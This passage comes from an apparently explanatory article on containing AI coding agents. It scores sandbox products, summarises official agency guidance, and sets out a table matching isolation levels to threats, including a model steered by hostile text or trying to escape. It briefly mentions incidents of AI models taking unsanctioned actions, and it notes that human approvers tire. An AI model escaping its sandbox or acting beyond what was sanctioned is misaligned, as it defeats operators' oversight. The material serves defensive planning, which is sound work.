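| Claude Code, run locally | 3 | 3 | 1 | No |
| nono | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| E2B with Warden | 4 | 2 | 2 | Yes |

E2B fails despite its microVM because the code inside can freely read the sandbox's secrets. Copying an API key into a verified virtual machine is the same mistake. The most common setup, according to georgebuilds, is a strongly isolated machine with an open network and exposed credentials.

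The scores work better as a list of questions for a vendor than as a ranking. The scheme grades a combination of two products by taking the higher score in each layer, which assumes that the products work together and that neither opens a way around the other. It gives microVMs the top strength rating, although Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor have both had flaws that could let code escape. According to the TechRadar piece, nearly all the scores come from product documentation rather than hands-on tests, and the scheme has no layer for what happens after containment fails. It measures whether logs exist, but not how quickly a warning reaches a person. The author is still inviting corrections.

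### Official guidance

The broadest official document so far is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. The agencies recommend several overlapping controls, isolation that limits the effects of a failure, and logs that agents can't alter. They also advise organisations to use agents only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They don't ask for a proof, so in effect they accept unproved layers and limit the harm a failure could do.

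Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC then issued interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. The advice grades network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to a locally hosted model with no external network. It grades the machine's isolation on a similar scale, from none to dedicated hardware. Where a failure would do more harm than an organisation can tolerate, Turner reports that the NCSC suggests extra safeguards, possibly including classifiers and "deterministic provers". This comes closest to the third position, but the NCSC presents provers as one option among several, and it plans to replace the advice with formal guidance.

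Both documents rely partly on human oversight, which doesn't suit the example server well. A million runs a year is more than 2,700 a day, and NVIDIA's red team warns that people who repeatedly have to approve actions start approving them without reading them. Reviewers could instead look at the few functions that trigger an alarm or request wider access.

Standards may eventually require more. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that organisations commonly asked NIST for standardised evaluation and a deterministic layer for enforcing policy. Unlike a language model acting as a judge, a deterministic layer always gives the same verdict for the same input, but that verdict can still be wrong, so a deterministic layer is no substitute for a sound one.

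### Choosing for the example server

The next table applies this to the example server. In the first column of protections, the function runs under the server's own account. In the other protection columns, the operator has moved the key and the test harness outside the boundary and switched off the network.

| Author | In-process checks | Kernel sandbox | Virtual machine | Proved boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
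| A model that makes mistakes | Reasonable only if the account can reach nothing valuable, because a slip in an allowed library can still damage files | Enough, because a mistake is very unlikely to include a kernel exploit | Optional, but gives each function a clean machine | Unnecessary, because mistakes don't exploit hypervisors |
| A model steered by hostile text | Not enough, because the text can contain a finished escape for the model to copy | Reasonable for a low-value host with prompt updates, because the attacker needs a kernel flaw that still works | The sensible default, because the attacker needs a much rarer flaw and the startup time costs little | Worth choosing if it costs little more, but it won't make the answer safe to use |
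| A capable person or model trying to escape | Not enough, because skilled people have repeatedly broken such checks | Not enough for anything valuable, because skilled teams keep finding kernel flaws | Reasonable if the operator could afford an escape, because hypervisors have flaws too | Needed if one escape would be unbearable, along with separate hardware against timing leaks |

The hardest part of using the table is choosing the row. An operator who writes every prompt and supplies all the data can reasonably use the first row. Once the server accepts a task description from a public repository or a file from a customer, the second row applies, even if nearly every function is still written only to do the task. The third row applies when attackers have a reason to target this server, or when the operator is testing whether a model can escape the sandbox.
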